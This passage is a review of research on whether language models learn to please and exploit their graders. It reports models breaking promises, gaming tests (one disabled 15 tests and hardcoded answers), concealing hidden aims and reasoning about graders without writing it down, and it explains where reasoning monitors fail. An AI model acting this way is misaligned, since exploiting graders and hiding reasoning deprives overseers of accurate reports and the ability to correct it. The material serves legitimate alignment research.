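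On short Python tasks, every model's gaps favored the authority it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing model, for example, wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users didn't than in the reverse case. On three other sets of programming tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the user-pleasing model had learned its aim least well. It had still moved toward users on all four sets, compared with the original. This suggests that the change in a gap from one version of a model to another is more trustworthy than the sign of a single gap.

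Another check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that an outside group, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded solutions that passed tests, and both models had learned to edit the tests. On short tasks, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's mean shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points, and Kimi K2.5's from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

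These results bear on whether training produces separate habits or a general model of the overseer. A model that had learned only a habit of editing test files would have no reason to start writing loops when it learns that a grader likes loops. The documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than the habit. The much smaller shift in Kimi K2.5 suggests that the same kind of training can leave another model with little more than the habit.

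### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints may behave differently from the released o3. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

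Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU law. The researchers put the probability of growth at practically 100% in each case. The gaps between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, although the preference for users over the EU law probably grew too (98%). Those gaps should have widened as much as the grader's if training had simply made the model more responsive to documents about any authority. In tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, however, the model probably moved away from the grader and toward users.

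Following a grader's preference for a style of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. In the test, a model needs an editing tool to complete a programming job, but it can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The figures below show how often each checkpoint made the promise and then broke it.

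| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

For the late checkpoint, the calculation is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21. The odds that it would break its promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. The difference was similar in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

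The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the finetuning, so the documents about a grader that rewards task completion did not make an honest model dishonest. They left its behavior roughly unchanged, whereas documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest. Perhaps the checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded only finished tasks, which would be a reasonable guess after training of this kind. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made those ideas more salient to the model.

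In the 9% condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as the authority that wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint therefore followed the grader over its developer in both conditions, and in one of them it behaved honestly as a result. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded the model was trustworthy.

### Stating the belief in the prompt instead

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes much less compute than finetuning dozens of copies. When they instructed a model to please a particular authority, the prompt-based test identified that authority correctly. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints leaned toward the grader in this test, but which one leaned further varied. When the preferences appeared in the system and developer messages, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they appeared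 in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 points in the early checkpoint to 69 in the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership went from 50 to 48. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on one.

A small change to the prompt could even reverse the result. With the preferences in the user's message, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 favored the grader over users by 40 points and over leadership by 19. After the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden bug, the model favored users over the grader by 5 points and leadership over the grader by 9.

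The likely explanation is that a stated conflict between authorities looks like a test. A model that notices this may choose the answer it thinks the testers want, and the late checkpoint reasoned more about tests and what testers want in its written thoughts. It also responded less to instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever it was following. Prompts may also create weaker beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models gave up beliefs from a prompt more easily when challenged than beliefs from document finetuning, even when the models had been trained to accept facts from the prompt.

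Højmark and colleagues also distrust the prompt-based results because those results contradict both the document-based ones and the expectation that more training produces more reward-seeking. This reasoning is partly circular, and they concede that their prompt-based results would look much the same whether or not reward-seeking had grown. At least one prompt-based experiment did find growth. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly favored hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on. The main support for the document-based method is still the check on models with known aims.

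### How far to trust the gap

The contrast between two authorities works only if both beliefs are active when the model writes its program, and often they were not. Models that could answer direct questions about the documents often didn't mention them while working. On the ten task sets with an ethical or safety conflict, the early checkpoint referred to the documents in about 1% of its longest pieces of reasoning and the late one in about 11%. On the four original sets, the models' reasoning mentioned almost only the grader's preferences. A model that recalls only what the grader wants might assume that users want the same thing, as in the single-belief design. In some responses, however, the model recalled both preferences and chose the grader's, including one where the late checkpoint broke its promise.

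The growth in the grader's favor also held, with a probability of at least 99.7%, when the researchers kept only responses that recalled the documents correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets, so the comparison relies on very little early data.

Poor recall may itself be a symptom of reward-seeking. After training on documents about both authorities, the leadership-pleasing model correctly stated the EU law's preference only 27% of the time, compared with 100% when the researchers left out the documents about the leadership. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's. A model may recall whatever matters to the authority it follows, in which case the tendency that the test is meant to measure causes part of the difference in recall.

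The documents may also have been more convincing about some authorities than about others. An automated grader might plausibly check code style, but a company's leadership is less likely to have a policy on quotation marks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this kind of finetuning sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one, and that checking whether it worked is as hard as finding out what any other model believes. Slocum and colleagues found in *Believe It or Not* (2025) that documents implant a belief best when they are consistent and state the claim directly, and that credible-looking sources add little.

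Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents could bias the gap measured at one checkpoint but could not explain a change in the gap between checkpoints trained on the same documents. That holds only if those differences affect both checkpoints in the same way. As a model gains experience with graders, it might find the grader documents more believable and the others less so. When the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one rated the documents about every authority slightly lower and showed no sign of special trust in the grader documents. They call this weak evidence, because a model's ratings may not reflect what it absorbed during finetuning.

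It is also unclear how widely the results apply, because the evidence of growth comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short and simple programming tasks. The list of authorities is incomplete, so something else, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does. Finetuning could also have changed the copies in ways unrelated to the intended beliefs. More capable models may notice that the beliefs are artificial. A search of about 80,000 responses found only one that suggested the information might be a "red herring", but the search could not detect doubts left unstated.

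For someone judging a training process, a large gap is more informative than a small one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked, so a gap near zero on a new model could mean only that the model never adopted the beliefs. It could also mean that the model doesn't follow its grader, or that it exploits the grader through habits, which a change of belief wouldn't affect. A large gap shows that the model is likely to exploit an error in its grader once it learns of one, but not that it has found any, so the developer still needs to measure the grader's actual errors.

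### A model that learned about 52 errors

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether a model that exploits some of a grader's errors will also exploit others. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues finetuned a Claude Haiku model on synthetic documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five.

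Memorized habits can't easily explain this result, because training had rewarded the model for putting chocolate in recipes but never for the five held-out behaviors. The model must have connected what it had read about those behaviors to a more general tendency to do what reward models prefer.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment using the same documents and Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They generated several responses to each prompt and scored each response by the number of errors it exploited. They removed any example that involved one of the five held-out errors. They trained one version of the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, which taught it to favor the high-scoring kind, and trained another to imitate the high-scoring responses.

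Both versions exploited the trained errors more often than before. Only the version that had learned from pairs exploited the held-out errors more often, while the imitating version exploited the held-out errors less than it had after reading the documents alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter may have missed some responses that could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, which taught the imitating version not to exploit those errors either. Learning from pairs would avoid this problem, because low-scoring responses usually exploited no errors, and the contrast taught the model to exploit errors in general. Two models with the same knowledge of a grader can therefore learn different policies if they are trained differently, so a developer can't predict the outcome from the number of grader errors alone.

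Further training taught the Llama model to conceal its aim. Afterward it almost never revealed the aim when questioned, even by an AI that already knew which errors to ask about. Asking a model whether it tries to please its grader is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does.

The experiments show that a model can learn a general policy of exploiting its grader's known errors when training pushes it hard in that direction. Neither shows that ordinary training would produce such a model. The researchers taught the errors on purpose, and in the replication they got most of the high-scoring responses by telling the model to maximize the reward model's score. The reward then counted only exploited errors. In an ordinary training run, a model would have to discover the errors by trial or infer them from what it learned in pretraining, and most of its reward might come from good answers.

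It is less clear whether the policy extends to errors that the training documents didn't describe. In another test, the researchers put a news article in the prompt that attributed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. They measured how much more often the model adopted the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model. Training increased this difference by 11 percentage points in the Claude model, but the increase in the Llama model was small and within the margin of error.

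## Reading models' reasoning and internal activity about graders

Besides changing a model's beliefs about its grader, developers can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, some of which concerns how they will be graded. Researchers can also partly translate a model's internal calculations into words. Both methods can reveal attention to a grader that behavior alone would hide, but a thought about the grader may not affect what the model does.

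### What o3 wrote about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3's written reasoning during its capabilities training, before any safety training. *Metagaming* is a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They use it for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, whether or not the model guesses correctly.

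In one test, the instructions forbade the model from using code for its calculations. It considered running code anyway and wondered whether anyone could tell. It then realized that a monitor would see the code run, so it obeyed. This reasoning fits an overseer-modeling policy, and it would have favored running the code if the model had thought nobody was watching.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya used an automated monitor to flag metagaming. The flagged share rose during training, both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which tempt a model to cheat, lie or hide its abilities. They also measured how often the model wrote that it was in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests, although the training included no such tests. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not simply started to call every task an alignment test. Earlier work showed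 that this kind of recognition changes how often the released o3 misbehaves.

Length doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, although longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a grader. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives made more difference than length. In another test, the model answers questions after being told that scoring above a certain threshold will block its release. Reasoning about being evaluated grew significantly in that version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block release.

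A simple keyword search would have missed part of the change, because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after a long manual review.

More reassuringly, successful exploitation of graders stayed very rare across all the training tasks in the period studied. The model never took on the kind of malicious persona that other researchers have produced by training models on bad behavior, and two sets of tests for such general misalignment found none. Misaligned actions did stay common in many of the alignment tests and increased in some, but the written reasoning didn't clearly explain them.

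If the model rarely gained reward from its graders' mistakes, those mistakes probably weren't the main reason it thought about graders more. Working out what a grader will check can also help a model do the task properly, for instance by leading it to test its program on unusual inputs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as broadly useful reasoning that isn't harmful in itself. Its growth shows that a model is practicing the skill it would need to model the overseer instead of the task, but the model may be using that skill to do good work.

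A task is also hard to separate from its grading. Someone who asks for a program that passes a test suite wants the model to think about the tests. One transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published comes from a quiz on whether a text is part of how the model's developers oversee it, which no model could answer without thinking about oversight. Schoen has since agreed that the concept is loose and needs better definitions. The change in the flagged share over a training run is more informative than the share itself, because the same loose definition applies at both ends of the run.

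### When the reasoning disappears

The released o3 had also been through safety training. The table shows how often the model's reasoning contained metagaming before and after that later training.

| Test | End of capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
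| A log that the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Later training barely changed the reasoning in the programming task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through safety training by revising its guess about what the training rewards, which may be easier than adopting the motives the developer intended.

In the question test, metagaming more than doubled and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The released model seemed to act partly on how its answers would affect its release or its abilities. A model can therefore reason about a test for purposes other than getting a high grade, and counting how often it does so doesn't show which purpose it has.

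The log test had the best result: falsification and similar misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to keep an honest log for the intended reasons, or it may still think about the grader without writing it down. Both explanations fit the numbers, and OpenAI is working on ways to tell them apart.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is another overseer, and it systematically misses thoughts that the model doesn't write down. If a developer penalized every mention of a grader, a model that stopped thinking about graders would get the same reward as one that only stopped mentioning them. For this reason, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against such reasoning may only teach a model to avoid detection. They are using models' written reasoning to check other detection methods while it remains readable.

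Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from different models and count only reasoning that an automated check had flagged first, so they are weak evidence of how often models consider graders silently.

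### Thoughts that never reach the page

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, reports that the model reasoned about graders, sometimes in writing and sometimes without writing it down. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote about a grader in tasks that mentioned none. In one task, the user wanted a lesson to go live automatically on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user what to do. Anthropic saw no clear examples of this in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its own success than earlier models did.

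A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training did something similar in a biology test. When two requirements conflicted, the model favored the one it expected the grader to check over the one it thought the grader probably couldn't verify. This is very close to exploiting a known gap in an overseer's knowledge, but the evidence is a single test transcript.

To look for thoughts the model did not write down, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns a network's internal activity into short English descriptions. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and picked 50 random tokens from the model's output in each one. The tool described the activity at each token, and a Claude model judged whether each description was about a grader or scoring rubric.

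In about 5% of episodes, it found signs of unprompted grader awareness that the model never put into words. It classed the awareness as exploitative in 0.5% of episodes, meaning the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes where the prompt itself mentioned grading, and Anthropic considers many of those fairly harmless.

The 5% figure could be too low. If a model thinks about its grader at 1% of the tokens in an episode, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one of them. The figure could also be too high because of false alarms. If the tool and the judge together wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, they would flag about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) even if no model ever thought about a grader. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the awareness is real, but that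 it does not trust the method for precise rates.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also cautions that because Claude models did much of the judging throughout Anthropic's assessment, agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. It accepts that monitors of written reasoning miss whatever a model leaves out, which is why Anthropic examines the model's internal activity.

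### A second look, with a second instrument

Anthropic examined the question more thoroughly in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The analysis used another version of that model and focused on programming tasks. Anthropic sorted the training environments by whether the risk of a model exploiting an AI grader was high or low. Unspoken awareness was much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there.

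In a commentary on the system card, Digital Applied (2026) reports unspoken awareness in about 24% of episodes in the high-risk group and exploitative awareness in about 6%. These secondhand figures are not comparable with the 5% and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, which are averages over many kinds of training.

Anthropic checked the tool's descriptions against a simpler measurement, a *probe*. The researchers recorded the network's activity on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code" and on versions that added, for example, that an AI judge would grade the code's style. The difference gave them a direction in the network's activity that corresponds roughly to "someone will grade this". Activity in the high-risk environments lay further along that direction than activity in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, activity was also further along it in episodes that the autoencoder had flagged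 than in the rest.

This makes it much less likely that the autoencoder invented the pattern, although both methods could be responding to the way the prompts are written. A third method used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity down into separate concepts. It failed to measure grader awareness, and Anthropic suspects the concept is too complex for the method as it was applied.

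Anthropic tracked passive awareness of a grader, exploitative awareness, and references in the written reasoning to guidelines that didn't exist. All three increased during training, passive awareness more than exploitative awareness. The monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder did, so a developer relying on written reasoning would have seen an increase but seriously underestimated how widespread awareness was.

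In one episode, a model's written reasoning differed from a description of its internal activity. The file history for a programming task included the reference solution, and no rule forbade looking at it. The model wrote that this was a graded task, used the solution, and justified its choice of a name partly because it matched the reference and partly because it was concise. At that point, the autoencoder's description of the model's internal activity referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering instead of an attempt to match the grader. The model's final report to the user did not mention the reference solution. Anthropic cautions that such descriptions can be wrong, and that even an accurate one shows only that the network associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on that idea.

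### Steering the model away from the grader

To find out whether the awareness affects behavior, Anthropic weakened it and watched what changed. If *v* is the direction for "someone will grade this" and *h* is the network's activity at some point, steering against the grader replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *c* × *v*,

where *c* sets the strength. The researchers did this at every layer of the network while the model worked on a sample of the high-risk tasks. They used three versions of *v*. One came from a prompt about grading in general, and the other two came from prompts about exploiting an AI judge.

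The steered model was less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its training reward for behavior also fell, most of all with the most specific version of *v*. The researchers did not measure other effects in detail, but the programs themselves seemed to change little.

This is the most direct evidence in either system card that attention to a grader earned a model reward. Anthropic remarks that the three habits are not obviously desirable. If they are not desirable, the graders systematically erred by rewarding remarks about the work, and the model earned that reward partly because its internal activity represented a grader. The error irritated users somewhat, but the experiment found no sign that it led the model to write bad code.

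Steering can have unintended effects, so the result depends on the controls. Anthropic kept the steering weak enough that the output hardly got worse, and for comparison it also steered with a meaningless direction taken from two sentences about a train. An earlier experiment on Opus 4.8 showed why these controls were needed. Misaligned behavior increased when Anthropic weakened the model's awareness of being tested. Steering with meaningless directions also increased it, though by less, and the steering noticeably damaged the output.

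Weakening the model's awareness of graders caused no serious rise in misaligned behavior, which is somewhat reassuring. But Anthropic did not test whether strengthening that awareness would make the model cheat more or find worse ways to please its grader.

Grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use inside Anthropic, so the model can apparently tell training tasks from ordinary work. The researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must therefore also trigger the habits.

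These results leave two accounts of what the grader representation does. The model may use it to predict what the grader will like and then write that. Or it may serve only as a cue, so that whenever a task resembles training, the model produces phrases that training rewarded, without predicting the grader's reaction. Weakening the representation would reduce the habits in both cases.

### Fixed habits or a flexible pursuit of approval

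A public dispute in August 2026 centered on these two accounts. It began with an essay by a programmer who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and can hardly recall either one cheating. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in tests by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that METR could not give it a meaningful score. An OpenAI model had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a security test. Still, these models are clearly useful for ordinary work, which they would hardly be if they treated every request as an exam to beat by any means.

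The essay explains this by distinguishing learned habits from a flexible pursuit of approval, which closely resembles an overseer-modeling policy. It claims that the faults people meet in everyday use are almost entirely habits, and that models flexibly pursue approval mainly in tasks that look as if they will be graded.

Its best evidence is that annoying phrases persist. After a user says that a certain kind of remark is irritating, Fable can accurately explain why the user dislikes it and then make the remark again, whereas a model trying to please the user would stop. If one phrase satisfies a judge on every task, training also needs to produce only a fixed habit, which fits the earlier comparison of how many bits it takes to encode habits and overseer models.

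Bronson Schoen, one of the two researchers behind the metagaming study, replied that the habit account predicts the behavior of newer models less and less well, citing the experiments with contrasting beliefs. He also thought the essay relied too heavily on one person's experience, since other users regularly see models exploit flaws in tests during ordinary programming. And he doubted that good software design is learned without grading, because AI developers probably have AI graders score it against written rubrics.

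The last point weakens the argument from good everyday behavior. Another participant suggested that it may be hard for a model to infer from a realistic task what a complex grader will reward, so its best strategy would be to do what the user seems to want. Such a model would be pleasant to work with even though it was still following an overseer-modeling policy.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. The essay's author accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, at least in some settings, and finds it plausible that they exploit flaws fairly regularly in everyday programming. Schoen accepts a narrower version of the essay's claim: how much behavior comes from habit and how much from pursuing reward probably depends on the context, and reward-seeking is probably weaker in ordinary use. They disagree mainly about how much of the misbehavior in ordinary use is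 a response to what models believe about a grader.

The annoying phrases can't settle this, because they don't show whose approval the model might be pursuing. Suppose the grader in training used a rubric that gave credit for saying that the work followed the instructions. A model pursuing that grader's approval would keep saying so however much the user objected, because the user's opinion never affected the score. The table shows what each account predicts under different changes.

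| What changes | Fixed habit | Pursuit of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user objects to the phrase | The phrase stays | The phrase goes if the model thinks the user's opinion affects the grade; otherwise it stays |
| The model learns that the grader now penalizes the phrase | The phrase stays | The phrase goes |
| The task no longer looks graded | The phrase stays, unless signs of grading were its trigger | The phrase becomes less common, or the model turns to pleasing the user |

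Only the second change produces a clear difference. Højmark and colleagues made that kind of change, but mostly with neutral style choices in short tasks. The decisive test would apply their method to phrases that users complain about, in long working sessions that resemble real use. One copy of the model would learn that the grader penalizes a phrase and that users like it, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies could recall what they had learned but still used the phrase equally often, the phrase would be a habit. If the first copy dropped it and the second kept it, Schoen's account would hold even for minor annoyances in everyday use.

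The sessions would need to be equally long with and without signs of grading, because most tasks that look graded are also long runs without supervision. Several users report that models cut corners mainly when nobody has checked on them for hours. One described leaving a model to work until every test passed, then finding that it had disabled 15 tests as impossible and written the expected answers to 10 others directly into the program. The model may have been responding to signs of grading, or it may have gotten stuck with nobody there to help.

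## Deciding whether a stronger overseer shrinks the advantage or moves it

A developer can strengthen an overseer by using a larger judge, giving it tools, or having a second AI system argue against each output. The stronger overseer will usually make fewer of the mistakes that reward a model for modeling the overseer, but the model may learn to exploit the ones that remain, and those may be harder to find than the ones the developer removed.

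How much the developer has gained from a stronger overseer depends on how many exploitable errors remain, how well the model predicts them, and how hard they are for anyone to notice. The overseer's accuracy isn't enough to measure that gain.

### The 1,000 questions with a better overseer

In the earlier example, the overseer misjudged 80 of 1,000 questions. The model predicted 60 of those errors and wrongly expected an error on 15 other questions, so it gained 45 marks by modeling the overseer. Suppose the overseer gets AI help that removes 48 of the 60 predictable errors and leaves the 20 unpredictable ones.

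| | Original overseer | Assisted overseer, same model | Assisted overseer, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the model predicts | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Errors it wrongly expects | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Marks for the task-following policy | 920 | 968 | 968 |
| Marks for the overseer-modeling policy | 965 | 965 | 976 |
| Advantage of modeling the overseer | 45 | −3 | 8 |

If the model still misjudges the overseer 15 times, it loses more marks than it gains by departing from the true answer, and a well-calibrated model would stop doing so. If a better model misjudges the overseer only 4 times, it gains 8 marks per 1,000.

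Removing errors also makes the remaining ones harder to exploit. With 60 errors to find, the model could raise up to 59 false alarms among the 920 questions the overseer judged correctly (6.4%) and still gain overall. With 12 errors to find, it could raise only 11 false alarms among 968 questions (1.1%). A more capable model may well be that precise, so an advantage that disappears for one model can return with its successor, even if the overseer stays the same.

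Now suppose specialists review the false answers that the overseer rewarded. They spot 54 of the original 60. If the 12 that the stronger overseer still rewards are subtler, and the specialists spot only 3 of them, the number of rewarded false answers that nobody notices rises from 6 to 9, even though the advantage has fallen from 45 marks to 8.

### How much a smaller advantage helps

In an idealized model of training, the log-odds that a model follows the overseer-modeling policy grow in proportion to that policy's advantage. If *p* is the probability of following it, *A* its advantage, *t* the length of training and *c* a constant for the speed of learning, then

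ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = starting value + *c* × *A* × *t*.

Cutting *A* from 0.045 to 0.008 makes any given shift take 45/8, or about 5.6, times as long.

That delay matters a lot if the model starts out honest. Suppose the odds of overseer-modeling start at 1 to 1,000 and the run lasts until *c* × *t* reaches 200. By the end, the model follows the overseer-modeling policy about 89% of the time with the larger advantage and about 0.5% of the time with the smaller one. An initial bias toward honesty, which pretraining might supply, can therefore outweigh a small advantage. But a run 5.6 times as long would bring the figure back to 89%, so in this mathematical model a smaller advantage only delays overseer-modeling.

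Real training is messier, but Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, observed a similar relationship between reward and speed. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using AI judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced these tricks unprompted, so the researchers first taught it to produce them at chosen rates. They defined the *exposure* of each of 14 tricks as how often the model produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took.

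The same experiment suggests one way a stricter overseer could speed up exploitation. Group-based training reinforces an accepted response more strongly when the judge rejects most of the others in its group. The judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the responses to easy ones, so training reinforced an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems, where all the exploitation happened. An overseer that rejects more of a model's ordinary mistakes lowers the acceptance rate, which strengthens the reinforcement of any exploit it still accepts. The delay could then be less than 5.6-fold.

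### When better evaluators only change the game

Cotra argues that more careful evaluators would "change the nature of the game", but that a model could still benefit from deceiving them. She imagines a developer who tries to teach honesty by having well-informed people grade how a model treats less-informed ones. The model talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. The developer hopes the model will learn to always expect a better-informed judge. Cotra replies that a model that understood its training well would know that the sequence ends with the best-informed people the developer can hire. The model could act as if those people graded everything and deceive only where it could fool them too.

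She thinks it would help to make the model prove its claims in mathematics or physics, where evidence is unusually easy to get and decisive. In policy or economics, evaluators must weigh softer arguments, and they may be predictably wrong about which ones are good. Training against a monitor has a similar weakness, since it can leave misbehavior that the monitor does not detect.

Cotra's argument makes it likely that some exploitable errors survive, but it doesn't show how many or whether the model could stay under a false-alarm limit as low as 1.1%. Her conclusion is therefore more convincing for a model that knows much more than its evaluators than for one that knows about as much as they do.

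Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a stronger overseer removes the whole advantage but the problem remains. In the story of the guarded diamond, the human simulator answers as an unaided person would. The developer then gives people AI assistants that do research, explain the results and help them operate the vault. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that these assistants are honest. People can now create and correctly label kinds of tampering that an unaided person would miss, so the original human simulator gets those cases wrong.

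A reporter that simulates an *assisted* person works out what people would conclude after all that research, so it matches every label they give. The direct translator matches the same labels, so the two reporters again score the same. Their answers differ only later, if the vault's AI tampers with the camera in a way that even assisted people can't understand.

Such tampering is possible because training a network may take fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge through research that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a network that predicts a protein's shape might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain it. If the developer has about as much computing power for the assistants as for the vault's AI, the AI may have learned things that the assistants can't explain to people in time.

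This example shows that removing the advantage isn't enough to make the direct translator win. Overseer errors don't reward the wrong policy here, because the assisted simulator never scores higher than the direct translator. Simulating a person and a team of research assistants probably takes more computation than simulating the person alone, which may count against the assisted simulator.

### Mistakes that judge and model share

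AI help is less useful when the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how common such shared mistakes are. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A useful measure has to subtract this:

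similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

In one study, nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, one large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better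 on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability rose, even between models from different developers. If that trend continues, a more capable AI assistant will catch more errors overall but will be less independent of the model it checks.

A false belief that the model and its overseer share adds nothing to the advantage of modeling the overseer, though the false answer still earns a reward and other AI checkers are likely to miss it. But similarity might help a model predict the mistakes of a less knowledgeable overseer with fewer false alarms. Goel and colleagues did not test this, and their correlational results can't show that making a judge less similar to the model would make it fairer.

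Independent errors also make exploits less rewarding. Suppose a developer picks one of three equally accurate overseers at random for each answer, and each has its own 12 predictable errors. A false answer that exploits one overseer's error has a one-in-three chance of approval, while the true answer has a two-in-three chance, so the false answer scores lower on average. Exploits can still be rewarded if at least two of the overseers share an error, or if the model can tell from the task which overseer it will face. This supports the view that varied, complex graders are harder to exploit than a single simple one.

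### Debate in theory and in training

Debate might shrink the advantage without requiring the overseer to know more than the model. In this training method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. In theory, the honest debater wins if both sides play as well as possible, because a false conclusion must rest on a false step that the honest debater can point out. The judge can then check that step without following the whole argument.

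The best-known objection is that a dishonest debater can *obfuscate*. It builds a long argument out of many plausible steps, knowing that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. The honest debater can't find the faulty step either, so it can't show the judge where the argument fails. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the only systematic experiment on debate she knew of, with human debaters, had concluded that dishonest debaters often have a winning strategy.

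Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied to this objection in 2025 by proposing different rules, called prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to locate a single flaw. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computation as its opponent needs. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

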